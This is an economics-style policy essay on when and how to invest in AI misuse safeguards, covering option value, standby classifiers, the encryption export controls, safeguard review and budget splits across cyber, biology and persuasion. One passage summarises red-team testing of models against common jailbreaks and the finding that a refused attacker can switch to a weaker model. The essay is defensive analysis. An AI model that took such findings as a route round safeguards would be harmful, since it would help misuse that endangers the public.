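pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers as soon as they learned that Fable 5 would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and security, even though Anthropic was promoting the model as a tool for drug discovery. Vetting would resolve much of this complaint for a researcher at a large company, but not for a retired virologist, a patient group studying a rare disease or a freelance penetration tester, who can't apply for Red Team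 Access as an individual.

Some of these exclusions are probably justified, since it is hard to check someone no employer will vouch for. But Anthropic already accepts individuals for defensive cyber work, so it evidently thinks it can verify some of them. It could test a similar tier for independent biologists, with tighter monitoring and access to fewer topics. Outsiders can't judge whether its programmes are too strict without knowing how many people apply, how many it rejects and how long they wait.

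## Timing the investment and keeping it reversible

Under the rule for choosing a date, the planner picks a month and commits to building the whole safeguard. Many planners can do better by building part of it, watching how the threat develops and deciding about the rest later. Economists have worked out how much that flexibility is worth.

### The value of deciding later

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the choice between preserving wild land and developing it. Development is permanent, but an owner who leaves the land alone can still develop it later. An owner who expects to learn more therefore has an extra reason to wait. Economists call the value of waiting option value or quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

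Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains where this value comes from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that land will be worth 100 if it stays wild, and either 180 or 40, with equal probability, if someone develops it. Development is worth 110 on average, so an owner who has to choose today develops. An owner who waits until the value is clear gets 180 half of the time and 100 the other half, an average of 140. The option value is the difference of 30, or E[max(*W*, *D*)] − max(E[*W*], E[*D*]), where *W* and *D* are the later values of wild and developed land and E means the average. It can't be negative, because the owner can always ignore new information.

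Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) applies similar reasoning to a company that can build a factory now or wait to see whether prices rise. In another invented example, the factory costs 900 and makes one item a year, which sells for 100 this year. Next year the price changes permanently to either 150 or 50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 200 after costs, while waiting a year is worth 341 because the company builds only if the price has risen. So a company can be right to delay an investment that would be profitable today.

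Fisher argues that the two theories are formally equivalent, but Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes them. Arrow and Fisher measure the value of learning to someone who is already waiting, while Dixit and Pindyck measure the net gain from waiting, after subtracting what is lost by delaying. If the company waited a year and learned nothing, its opportunity would be worth 182. Learning adds 159, bringing the total to 341. Building at once would be worth 200, so the net gain from waiting is 141. A planner deciding on a safeguard needs the net figure because the safeguard provides no protection during the delay.

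The OECD notes that both the costs of a policy and the benefits at stake may be irreversible, and gives fishing fleets as an example of an investment that is hard to put to another use. A company that trains a classifier for a threat that never comes can't get its money back, which is a reason to wait. But some of the harm from misuse is permanent too, so option value doesn't always favour waiting, and acting early may keep a planner's choices open.

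Waiting also helps only if the planner learns something in time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends asking whether evidence is likely to arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in, and whether anyone can collect it faster. New test results appear every few months in cyber, but a laboratory trial in biology can take so long that people have stopped using the models it tested by the time the results arrive.

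### Keeping a safeguard on standby

In the earlier invented cyber case, a safeguard cost 40 and could prevent a loss of 100. Suppose the threat now has a 50% chance of arriving. The average loss without the safeguard is then 50, which is more than the safeguard costs, so a planner who can only build it now or never build it should build it.

A third choice is to pay 8 for a safeguard that staff have tested but left switched off. If the threat arrives, the planner switches it on at the full cost of 40, but some of the avoidable loss has happened by then. The table leaves out losses that the safeguard could never prevent.

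| Choice | Threat does not arrive | Threat arrives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Never build | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Standby, 20% of the loss gets through | 8 | 68 | 38 |
| Standby, 30% of the loss gets through | 8 | 78 | 43 |
| Start from nothing when the threat arrives, 50% gets through | 0 | 90 | 45 |

Standby is the cheapest choice if the planner can activate the safeguard before 24% of the loss has occurred. If activation takes longer, building now is cheaper. If the loss builds up evenly over 20 months, it reaches 24% in a little under five months, so a company that needs four months to notice the threat and respond should choose standby, and one that needs six should build now.

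In general, standby beats building now when:

*r* + *p* × *d* × *eL* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here *r* is the cost of being ready, and *d* is the share of the avoidable loss that occurs before activation. The left side is the total cost of standby, including preparation and delay. The right side is the average saving from not paying for a safeguard that turns out to be unnecessary. When *d* is 20%, the left side is 18 and the right side is 20.

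With that delay loss, standby is the cheapest choice in the table for probabilities between about 27% and 53%. This range includes the ordinary 40% threshold, so standby is most useful when advisers disagree about whether *p* is above or below it. Below 27%, the planner should spend nothing unless the threat arrives, and start building then. Above 53%, the planner should build now.

A developer can keep a cyber classifier on standby by running it in the background, where it records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. This takes some computing, but staff learn the false-positive rate before the classifier blocks any legitimate requests. The classifier still needs upkeep, because staff leave and a classifier trained on last year's requests may fail with this year's model. If readiness costs 8 a year and the planner must wait two years to learn whether the threat is real, the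 average cost of standby rises from 38 to 46, and building at the start would have been cheaper.

Standby suits biology less well, because most of the loss may come before anyone can respond. In the earlier invented biology case, a safeguard cost 10 and could prevent a loss of 160. Suppose the threat has a 10% probability, standby costs 2, and 90% of the loss happens before activation. With standby, spending and losses together average 17.4, compared with 10 for building now and 16 for doing nothing.

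The result changes if the trigger is a test result rather than an attack. If laboratory trials gave enough warning to limit the delay loss to 5%, standby would cost only 3.8. A planner who wants to wait in biology therefore must fund good, frequent tests, and should build now if those tests don't exist.

### Why safeguards are hard to remove

Waiting has a further advantage if a safeguard would be hard to remove. Past spending is one cause of this lock-in. Suppose a classifier cost 30 to build, costs 10 a year in computing and blocked work, and prevents 4 a year of harm. The company should switch it off, but the manager who approved the 30 may not want to admit it was wasted. Past spending can also be a good reason to keep a safeguard. If the classifier prevented 12 a year of harm, it would be worth running even if it never earned back the cost of building it.

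Laws and standards last longer than company policies. A developer can retrain a classifier in weeks, but a legislature may need years to amend a statute. Rules that name a technical limit are especially likely to become outdated, since the limit stays fixed while computers improve. California's SB 53 partly avoids this by requiring developers to publish their own frameworks, which they can update. However, a developer can also update its framework to require less.

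A safeguard can outlast its purpose even if everyone involved is honest, because some people come to depend on it for their jobs or profits. An agency that issues licences needs staff to review applications, and those staff know more about the dangers they guard against than about the work they delay. Companies that sell identity checks will want developers to keep requiring them. Developers that charge for trusted access have a commercial reason to keep the public version restricted.

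Ending an identity-checking programme wouldn't undo a leak of the records it collected. A developer that verifies biologists may collect passports, employment records and descriptions of unpublished research. A thief could steal these records, and police or other agencies may later want to use them for something else. The developer can reduce these risks by deleting documents after checking them and keeping only a record that the person passed.

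A defence can also draw attention to the wrong threat. A classifier built to stop beginners from making known weapons produces detailed records of beginners asking about known weapons but few of trained scientists doing something new. Managers who plan next year's budget from those records will tend to buy more of the same defence. Resilience measures that work against several threats, such as disease surveillance, are less exposed to this mistake than a vaccine against a single virus.

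### The encryption export rules

US controls on encryption exports illustrate most of these causes. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of possible keys, so longer keys are harder to guess.

*The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes how the rules developed. Diffie helped invent the form of encryption that protects internet commerce, and he and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company, so they weren't neutral. But much of their account is a matter of public record.

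| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| Cold War | The government treats encryption as a munition, and each export needs its own licence |
| 1992 | Quicker approval for some products with keys of up to 40 bits |
| 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over most commercial licences from the State Department |
| September 1998 | Freer exports with keys of up to 56 bits |
| January 2000 | Key length stops being a major factor |
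| July 2000 | No licence needed for exports to the European Union and several other countries |

The government had serious reasons for the controls, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* lists as national security, foreign policy and law enforcement. Intelligence agencies relied on intercepting foreign messages, and widespread encryption would have made that much harder. Diffie and Landau themselves judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. The government's mistake was therefore to keep the controls after the conditions that made them work had gone.

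The 40-bit limit allowed about a trillion keys, and in 1992 a personal computer could try them all in a month or so. A 56-bit key was about 65,000 times harder to break. But each time the government relaxed the limit, customers already wanted longer keys. By the time it accepted 56 bits, customers around the world wanted 128.

A rule meant for foreigners also weakened security at home. The typical US computer company made more than half of its sales abroad, and producing separate domestic and foreign versions was expensive, so many American customers got the weaker version too. Diffie and Landau think officials came to value this effect at least as much as the effect on exports. Peter Swire interprets the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 similarly. He told Stokel-Walker that the government used export controls, but that its "real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". The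 government itself presented the order as a restriction on foreigners.

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) collects evidence on the cost of US export controls on encryption. In 1998 a research institute projected that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The government dropped most of them soon afterwards, so nobody can check the projection. There is firmer evidence from a June 1999 count, which found more than 500 companies in nearly 70 countries outside the United States making or selling encryption products, on average comparable in quality to American ones. By then the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreign buyers. Kehl and her colleagues worked for a think tank that supports strong encryption, and the benefits to intelligence agencies are secret, so the public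 record covers the costs of the controls much more fully than the benefits.

Officials had good advice well before they acted on it. Congress had asked the National Research Council for a study, and 13 of the 16 experts on its panel received security clearances. Many opponents of the government's policy expected the panel to side with the government, but in 1996 it concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages and recommended looser controls. The government made the main change to the controls three and a half years later.

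The law and the institutions both contributed to the delay. Under the munitions rules, officials could refuse an export without considering whether the buyer could get the same product elsewhere. When the Commerce Department took over in 1996, State Department staff moved with the work, so people expected little change. The government also kept trying to use the outdated restrictions to bargain, offering looser export rules if companies promised to give it a way to read encrypted messages.

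The weakness remained long after the rules were relaxed in 2000, because software makers had built the "export-grade" option into their products and many website operators never switched it off. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports a March 2015 scan of popular websites, in which 8.4% of those offering secure connections still supported one kind of export-grade encryption. This let a skilled attacker break into connections that should have been safe. After the researchers announced the problem, browser makers and website operators responded, and David Adrian later told Threatpost that about 1% of servers still supported it.

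### Why recent AI safeguards changed faster

AI safeguards have so far been much easier to reverse than the encryption rules, which took more than seven years to get from the 40-bit limit to a general relaxation. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an export-control order ended after 18 days, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes a change made 59 days after the model's launch.

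Most of the difference probably comes from who controlled the safeguard. Anthropic runs its classifiers on its own computers, so it can change them for everyone at once, and it hears from annoyed customers within hours. When it agreed to make Fable 5's hidden restriction visible, it told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". The encryption rules, by contrast, depended on legislation, several government departments and software on millions of other people's machines.

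Starting with a strict safeguard is more reasonable when it is easy to loosen later. Matt Suiche, a security researcher, complained that Fable 5 treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work. But according to cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), he would rather block too much at first and relax later than start too loose. Anthropic defended its biology block similarly, saying it had expected many false positives "in the near term" and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

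This argument works only if the loosening happens. Anthropic has loosened its safeguards several times, but under pressure from customers who could leave. Independent virologists are a small group and exert much less pressure than programmers do, and Fable 5 still blocked their questions, among others, after August. A company can also remove useful protection as quickly as needless restrictions, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its framework. The public needs a way to tell whether a change has improved a safeguard or only weakened it.

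The short duration of the June order is also weak evidence that future government restrictions will be brief, because no agency had formed around it and no company had redesigned its products to comply. A similar order that lasted two years would be harder to lift.

### Publishing a model's weights

Doing too little can also be irreversible. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a classifier later or switch the model off, but once it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies. The US government met the same problem in the 1990s, when Philip Zimmermann's free encryption program, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, spread to users abroad. A grand jury investigation of Zimmermann ended without charges, and a conviction wouldn't have removed the copies already abroad.

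A short delay can be worthwhile even when publication looks good on average. Suppose, as an invented example, that publishing a model brings benefits of 100, of which 10 come in the first six months. There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability nobody has noticed, in which case publishing it causes harm of 500.

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Publish now | +50 |
| Wait six months without testing, then publish | +40 |
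| Wait six months with tests that find half of dangerous abilities | +60.5 |
| Wait six months with tests that always find the danger | +81 |

The delay loses 10 and has no benefit unless the developer uses the time to test for the danger. In this example, waiting is worthwhile even if the tests would find the danger only about a quarter of the time.

The case for delay is weaker if an equally capable open-weight model already exists, because publishing another one adds little harm. Some users also want a model that nobody can withdraw. A bank in Europe that lost access to Claude in June, for example, could have kept working with a model on its own computers. A developer that waits six months can still provide that benefit, but it can't take the model back once it has published the weights.

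### Reviewing a safeguard

If a restriction has an expiry date, someone has to make the case for keeping it, but this works badly if officials can renew it without evidence. One of the two laws behind the encryption controls expired in August 2001, but the president used emergency powers to keep the general system of export controls going. A useful expiry clause would therefore list the evidence needed for renewal, such as how many harmful requests the safeguard stopped in tests and how much legitimate work it blocked.

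Whether a safeguard expires or continues by default should depend on which would be worse, dropping it by mistake or keeping it by mistake. A broad block on hacking requests could lapse after six months unless the developer renews it, because it hinders defenders every day and attackers can soon get similar models elsewhere. A narrow block on help with biological weapons could stay until someone shows that it is unnecessary, because one mistaken lapse could be catastrophic.

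Deadlines can also protect individual applicants. Under the January 2000 encryption rules, the government was supposed to finish its review of an ordinary commercial product within 30 days. If the exporter heard nothing by then, it could ship. Officials could still ask for more information or more time, an exception that Diffie and Landau (2007) criticised as vague in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th and the 21st Centuries*. They also recommended wider rights of appeal and periodic reviews of whether export policy was effective. A trusted-access programme could adopt a safer version of this rule, in which reviewers who miss a deadline must explain the delay and set a new deadline, instead of the application being approved automatically.

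A reviewer needs at least two error rates: the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks and the share of harmful requests that it misses. Staff can estimate the first by counting the harmless requests in a random sample of blocked ones, if they also know the total number of harmless requests.

Missed attacks are much harder to count because they are so rare. If reviewers read 3,000 requests that got through and find nothing harmful, they can be about 95% confident that the harmful share is below 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000, they would have to read 300,000 and find nothing harmful. A better method is to plant harmful requests and see how many the classifier catches. If it stops 190 of 200, its catch rate is probably between about 92% and 98% for requests of that kind, but real attackers may try something the testers didn't think of.

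Outside testers make such results more believable. According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model returned in July and agreed that they were extremely strong. That judgement was about how well the safeguards resisted misuse. A complete review would also have measured how much harmless work they interrupted.

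Comparison groups can show how much a safeguard hinders its users. A developer could relax a low-risk restriction for a random 5% of users and compare how much work they finish with everyone else. It could also introduce the change at different times in different countries. This method is poor at measuring rare attacks. If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, a group of 100,000 users contains about one, which is too few to detect even a doubling of successful attacks. A developer also should not experiment on users with restrictions that guard against a catastrophe. It can instead test looser versions of those restrictions on planted requests and on staff who volunteer to work with them.

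### What a quiet year can prove

Whether an attack happened is a poor test of a safeguard, though many people would use it, because a quiet year can mean that the safeguard worked or that there was no threat. Suppose a planner gives a threat a 50% chance of being real. If it is real, the yearly chance of an attack is 30% without a safeguard and 6% with one.

| | Chance the threat is real after one quiet year | After five quiet years |
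|---|---|---|
| **No safeguard** | 41% | 14% |
| **Safeguard in place** | 48% | 42% |

The better a safeguard works, the less anyone learns from the absence of attacks. Five years without an attack are good evidence that the threat was imaginary if the safeguard was never built, but very weak evidence if it was.

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the usual example. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing their systems. When only scattered failures occurred on 1 January 2000, some people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

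The Y2K faults were real. One that was missed in Sheffield, England, caused a hospital computer to give more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a screening test. But critics had a good argument that some of the spending was unnecessary, since countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared less and had little more trouble than the United States. The comparison suggests that they were right, but not how much of the spending was unnecessary, because those countries also benefited from repairs that international software companies had already made.

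In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Officials feared a pandemic like that of 1918, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 45 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme in December, after doctors noticed an increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later estimates put the increase at roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

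The pandemic never came, and vaccination wasn't the reason, because the virus didn't spread in countries that hadn't vaccinated people either. The programme was therefore over-preparation, but the decision may still have been reasonable in March 1976, when nobody knew what the virus would do.

The government could have kept its options open by making the vaccine, storing it and waiting for a second outbreak, as at least one of its advisers suggested. Storage would have avoided almost all of the injuries. Officials who wanted to vaccinate at once replied that flu can spread faster than doctors can give injections, the same worry about delay that decided the invented cyber case. By the autumn, however, months had passed without another outbreak, which strengthened the case for storing the vaccine. A planned review before the first injection would have given officials a chance to act on that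 evidence.

A government may get little credit for preparation, even when it knows the preparation is worthwhile. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared presidential election results with federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but, on average, did not respond to spending on preparation. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

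They suggest several possible reasons. Relief mostly goes to individuals, while preparation mostly pays for things a whole community shares. The benefits of preparation may arrive after the president has left office. Voters can also easily see a relief cheque, but they can't see how bad a flood would have been without the new defences.

The $15 figure is an average for US spending on natural disasters, so it doesn't show that the next dollar would do as much good. It also can't be applied to AI safeguards, whose effectiveness is far less certain. The finding about voters probably applies better. Voters may not credit a minister whose spending on disease surveillance prevents an epidemic, and a developer's customers notice when a classifier blocks their questions but not when it stops an attack. Publishing the results of planted tests would at least give voters and customers something to judge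 besides the inconvenience.

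## Dividing the budget among cyber, biology and persuasion

A planner with a fixed budget usually can't buy every safeguard that passes the cost-loss test. Money spent on patching hospital software isn't available for disease surveillance, and a developer's best engineers can work on only one classifier at a time. Ranking the three domains by danger and funding the worst first often wastes money, because the ranking doesn't measure how much difference the next million would make in each domain.

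### Comparing the last unit spent

A better rule is to divide the money so that the last million spent in each domain prevents the same expected harm. If the last million in cyber prevents more harm than the last million in biology, the planner should move money from biology to cyber until the two are equal. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) reaches the same condition for a government defending two targets against terrorists.

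In an invented example, a planner has a budget of 26, and the harm prevented in each domain is a weight multiplied by the square root of the spending there. The weight reflects how likely the threat is, how much damage it would do and how well money works against it. Suppose the weights are 3 for cyber, 4 for biology and 1 for persuasion. The planner prevents the most harm by spending in proportion to the square of each weight, which means 9 on cyber, 16 on biology and 1 on persuasion. The total harm prevented is then 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 26. Moving one unit of spending from cyber to biology would reduce the harm prevented in cyber by 0.51 and increase it in biology by only 0.49.

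Funding the worst threat first would put the whole budget into biology and prevent 4 × √26, or 20.4. The planner would lose more than a fifth of the possible benefit despite being right about which threat was worst.

A common alternative is to spend in proportion to expected harm, which Saeri and colleagues describe as the advice of ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management. This works badly when money is much more effective in one domain than in another. Suppose biology threatens twice as much harm as cyber, but biology's weight is 2 and cyber's is 6 because a few cheap patches would stop many cyberattacks. With a budget of 30, proportional spending gives biology 20 and cyber 10 and prevents 27.9 units of harm, while giving biology 3 and cyber 27 prevents 34.6.

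Mueller and Stewart complain in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* that counterterrorism agencies often identify a possible source of harm and try to do something about it without working out how likely an attack is, how much damage it would do and how much the spending would reduce the risk.

### When the weights are wrong

No one knows the real weights, and biology may not have just one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends modelling different attackers separately, because a lone beginner still struggles in the laboratory, an organised group can pool its skills and equipment, and an insider can bypass identity checks.

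A planner can be quite wrong about a weight and still divide the money fairly well. The table shows how much harm three splits prevent if biology's true weight differs from the 4 the planner assumed.

| True weight of biology | Planned split (9, 16, 1) | Equal thirds | Everything on biology | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 17.7 | 10.2 | 19.1 |
| 4 | 26 | 23.6 | 20.4 | 26 |
| 8 | 42 | 35.3 | 40.8 | 43.9 |

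If biology's true weight is 2, the planned split prevents 94% of what a perfectly informed planner could prevent, while putting everything into biology prevents only 53%. Even if the true weight is 8, the planned split prevents slightly more than spending everything on biology.

The planned split does well because of diminishing returns. In cyber, the first four units of spending prevent 6 units of harm and the next five prevent only 3, so putting a few units in the wrong domain changes the total little. If returns did not diminish, the planner should put the whole budget into the domain with the highest weight, and a mistake would greatly reduce the harm prevented. Spending 26 units on biology would prevent 104 units of harm if its weight were 4 but only 52 if its weight were 2, while spending the same amount on cyber would prevent 78.

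The rule can fail when a safeguard does nothing below a minimum size. Half a vaccine factory makes no vaccine. Suppose the biology safeguard needs at least 20 units to work at all. The planned 16 is then wasted, and the whole budget prevents only 10. The planner has to compare complete packages instead:

- Spending 20 on biology and dividing the other 6 between cyber and persuasion prevents 25.6.
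- Leaving biology out prevents 16.1.

The larger biology programme is clearly worth funding here, but if biology's true weight is 2, it has only a narrow advantage, 16.7 to 16.1. Minimum sizes also make across-the-board cuts dangerous. If a finance ministry trims every programme by a tenth, one programme may lose a tenth of its benefit while another falls below its minimum size and loses all of it.

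The square-root formula always gives every domain some money because, under it, the first small sum is always very effective. Real safeguards may not work like that. The invented persuasion safeguard that wasn't worth buying at any probability should get nothing, even if that leaves persuasion unfunded. Bier likewise finds that leaving a low-value target undefended can be the best choice, especially when the budget is tight.

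Politics tends to spread money more evenly. Bier describes a US formula for terrorism grants that guaranteed each state 0.75% of the total, so about 40% of the money was divided equally, regardless of a state's size or risk. A separate programme for the highest-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. An official in a rural county in Washington state said that the county was receiving equipment it wouldn't use and that Seattle needed more. In the invented case, equal thirds prevent 23.6 instead of 26, a modest loss. With three domains, an equal split is a tolerable fallback when nobody can agree on the weights. It gets worse as the number of recipients grows and more of them face little danger.

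### Forecast errors that come together

Spreading money over three domains protects a planner best if the forecasting errors in each are unrelated. The errors may be related, since general improvements in AI could make models better at hacking, biology and persuasion at once.

Test scores partly support this worry. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed a public leaderboard of AI models. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve tests, a single underlying factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation, so a model that was good at one test was usually good at the others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds that one capability score predicts most results well, though some models specialise. Claude models, for example, have tended to be strong at coding and weaker at vision and mathematics.

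Part of this pattern arises simply because newer models are better at everything, which a forecaster already expects. The relevant question is whether a model that beats the trend in one subject also beats it in others. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to about 60%, so much of the correlation remains. But the leaderboard mixes large and small models released at about the same time, and some of the remaining correlation may just reflect differences in size. None of the twelve tests measured misuse or persuasion.

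*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that the link between abilities may be weakening. On four common tests, the main factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models appeared later in 2024. The 64% figure comes from just four models, so it is weak evidence at most.

Forecasters also don't always make the same error in every area. In the AI Digest survey, people underestimated progress in hacking but not in mathematics or in fixing software. Errors about harm may be less closely linked across areas than errors about test scores, because a would-be bioterrorist, unlike a hacker, still has to succeed in a laboratory.

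Even a moderate link between the threats can matter a lot. Suppose each of the three has a 20% chance of arriving early. In the first column below, they are independent. In the second, there is a 20% chance of a surge in general AI progress. Each threat has an 80% chance of arriving early if the surge happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't, so its overall chance is still 20%.

| Threats that arrive early | Independent | Linked by general progress |
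|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 69% |
| One | 38% | 13% |
| Two | 10% | 8% |
| All three | 0.8% | 10% |

The link makes bad years rarer but much worse. A government that planned for one emergency at a time would be prepared for most of the bad years in the first column, but for fewer than half of those in the second.

Linked errors affect the size of the budget more than its division. If all three weights are twice as high as the planner thought, the best split of 26 is still 9, 16 and 1, but the best total may be far larger. Suppose the planner thinks preventing one unit of harm is worth two units of money, which makes 26 the right budget for the original weights. Doubling all the weights raises the right budget to 104. A planner should therefore argue about the total if the worry is that AI is progressing faster than expected everywhere, and about the split if the worry is about a particular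 domain.

### Attackers who go elsewhere

The allocation rule treats each domain as separate, but attackers can respond to a defence by switching targets. Suppose a gang can break into either a water company or a retailer. A successful attack does 100 units of damage at the water company and 40 at the retailer. The gang would gain equally from either, so it picks the one where it is more likely to succeed. At first it has a 30% chance at the water company and a 40% chance at the retailer, so it attacks the retailer, and the expected loss is 16. The government then helps the retailer cut the gang's chance there to 20%. The gang switches to the water company, and the expected loss rises to 30.

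Bier calls a target like this retailer "too secure" because its defences push too much risk onto something more valuable. In Bier's analysis, the attacker can see every defence, but the defender is unsure what the attacker wants. Because of this uncertainty, strengthening one target makes an attack on the other more likely but not certain. Bier also points out that occasional small attacks can be a sign of a good strategy if they replace larger ones.

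How far attackers would move between cyber, biology and persuasion depends on what they want. A ransomware gang that finds hacking too difficult might turn to romance scams, but it has no reason to make a biological virus. A state that wants to disrupt an election could switch between hacking a party's emails and running fake online personas. A group that wants mass casualties might consider both a pathogen and an attack on a power grid. Most shifting probably happens within a domain, as attackers look for an easier victim or a model that is easier to misuse.

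In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues, who work with the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested how well leading models resisted common jailbreaks in cyber and several weapons domains. Protection varied widely, both between companies and between domains at the same company. One developer's newer model fixed the weaknesses found in biology but did no better in other domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that someone refused by one model could look for another that will help. The tests left out more elaborate attacks that adapt to a model's answers, so a good result doesn't prove that a model is secure.

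If attackers can try several companies' models, spending on safeguards does the most good where they are weakest. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models, whose safeguards independently stop 95%, 50% and 20% of attackers. Someone who tries all three fails only if all three stop them, which happens 9.5% of the time. Raising the best company's rate from 95% to 99% increases that to 9.9%, while raising the worst company's from 20% to 60% increases it to 28.5%.

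The best company can't spend its own budget on a competitor's classifier, so this is mainly a job for governments or for an agreement between developers. Bier finds that defenders who decide separately do worse than a single defender who decides for everybody, because each ignores the risk it pushes onto the others. Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard based on methods some developers already use in their products. This standard would probably cost the weaker companies less than inventing new defences, but it wouldn't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

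### Safeguards that work in several domains

*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) extends the problem of defending several sites in ways that apply to AI misuse. In one version, the government can also pay for border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site at once if they succeed. These measures don't push attackers from one site to another, and the government doesn't have to guess which site attackers will choose.

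Account monitoring, identity checks and incident response play a similar role for AI developers. A cluster of accounts paid for with the same stolen card could belong to hackers, fraudsters or an influence operation, and the developer can investigate before it knows which. A team that can ban accounts, warn victims and contact the police is useful whatever the crime. Saeri and colleagues make a related argument that protecting a model's weights and filtering its inputs and outputs could reduce many risks at once, because the same model can contribute to all of them.

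These shared measures protect against being wrong about which domain will cause trouble first. Suppose a planner can afford only one safeguard. A specialised one prevents 30 units of harm if its domain is the first to cause trouble and nothing otherwise, while a shared one prevents 12 units in any domain. The shared safeguard prevents more harm on average unless the planner has more than a 40% chance of guessing the domain correctly (12 ÷ 30). Someone who thinks all three domains are equally likely should buy the shared one, and someone who is 60% sure that it will be cyber should buy the specialised cyber safeguard.

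Shared measures have limits. Software can flag a suspicious account in any domain, but a reviewer who understands malware may not recognise a dangerous virology experiment, so the developer still needs specialists in each domain. A shared measure can also fail in every domain at once, since an attacker with a convincing stolen identity may pass the same check for cyber and for biology. And protection in one domain doesn't necessarily extend to another, as the uneven FAR.AI results show. For example, a company may have trained its classifier only on biology.

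Another of Powell's versions covers dangers that are partly deliberate and partly natural, such as bioterrorism and new diseases. Attackers can undermine a defence by switching to a weaker target, but disease surveillance would still help against natural outbreaks. A planner who counts only the attacks will therefore spend too little on surveillance.

### Holding some money back

A planner could also keep part of the budget for surprises, but a reserve can add little value as a way to correct a bad split. Suppose biology's weight is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and the planner will find out which halfway through the year. Committing the whole budget at the start prevents 26 units of harm on average. Holding back half until then raises the average to only 26.8, assuming late money works as well as early money. If the delay causes more than 0.8 units of extra harm, committing everything at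 the start is better.

Reserves are more valuable against threats that nobody has budgeted for, such as a new method of attack that makes existing defences useless. A simple way to choose the size of the reserve is to treat the surprise as a fourth domain. If there is a 10% chance each year of a surprise with a weight of 20, its average weight is 2, and the best reserve is about 3.5 out of 26. In nine years out of ten the reserve goes unused, and spending on the other domains prevents 24.2 instead of 26. In the tenth year the reserve prevents another 37, which raises the average from 26 to 27.9.

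This calculation assumes that unspent money has no other use. If the planner can carry it forward, the reserve costs less and should be larger. It should also be larger if surprises in the three areas tend to happen together, because a reserve sized for one emergency would be too small for three.

The planner has to be able to use the reserve quickly. A planner with money in reserve can't hire an experienced virologist in a week, and may need months to sign a contract with a new supplier. Staff who can move between areas are often a better reserve, like those Anthropic moved to cyber safeguards before it launched Fable 5. A smaller developer or a health ministry has fewer people to move, so it may need to train staff in a second speciality in advance.

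### Plans that do tolerably under many forecasts

Robust decision-making, a method associated with the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organisation, assumes that nobody can agree on one forecast. Analysts test several plans against many possible futures, often thousands, and look for the conditions in which each does badly. They then change the most promising plans to remove the worst weaknesses and test them again. The aim is a plan that does tolerably in most of the futures, even if it isn't the best in any.

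The table applies a very small version of this to the invented budget. Each figure is the harm a plan prevents in a given future, as a percentage of the most that could be prevented in that future. Each plan lists spending on cyber, biology and persuasion, in that order.

| Future | 9, 16, 1 | 10, 12, 4 | Equal thirds | Everything on biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as expected (3, 4, 1) | 100% | 97% | 91% | 78% |
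| Biology's weight halves | 94% | 97% | 93% | 53% |
| Biology's weight doubles | 96% | 89% | 81% | 93% |
| Cyber's weight doubles | 94% | 94% | 87% | 55% |
| Persuasion's weight rises to 5 | 83% | 92% | 98% | 57% |
| **Worst result** | **83%** | **89%** | **81%** | **53%** |

The original split's one clear weakness is that it does badly if persuasion turns out to matter much more than expected. Moving three units to persuasion, and one from biology to cyber, gives 10 units for cyber, 12 for biology and 4 for persuasion. The new plan loses 3% if the weights are as expected, but it raises the worst result from 83% to 89%.

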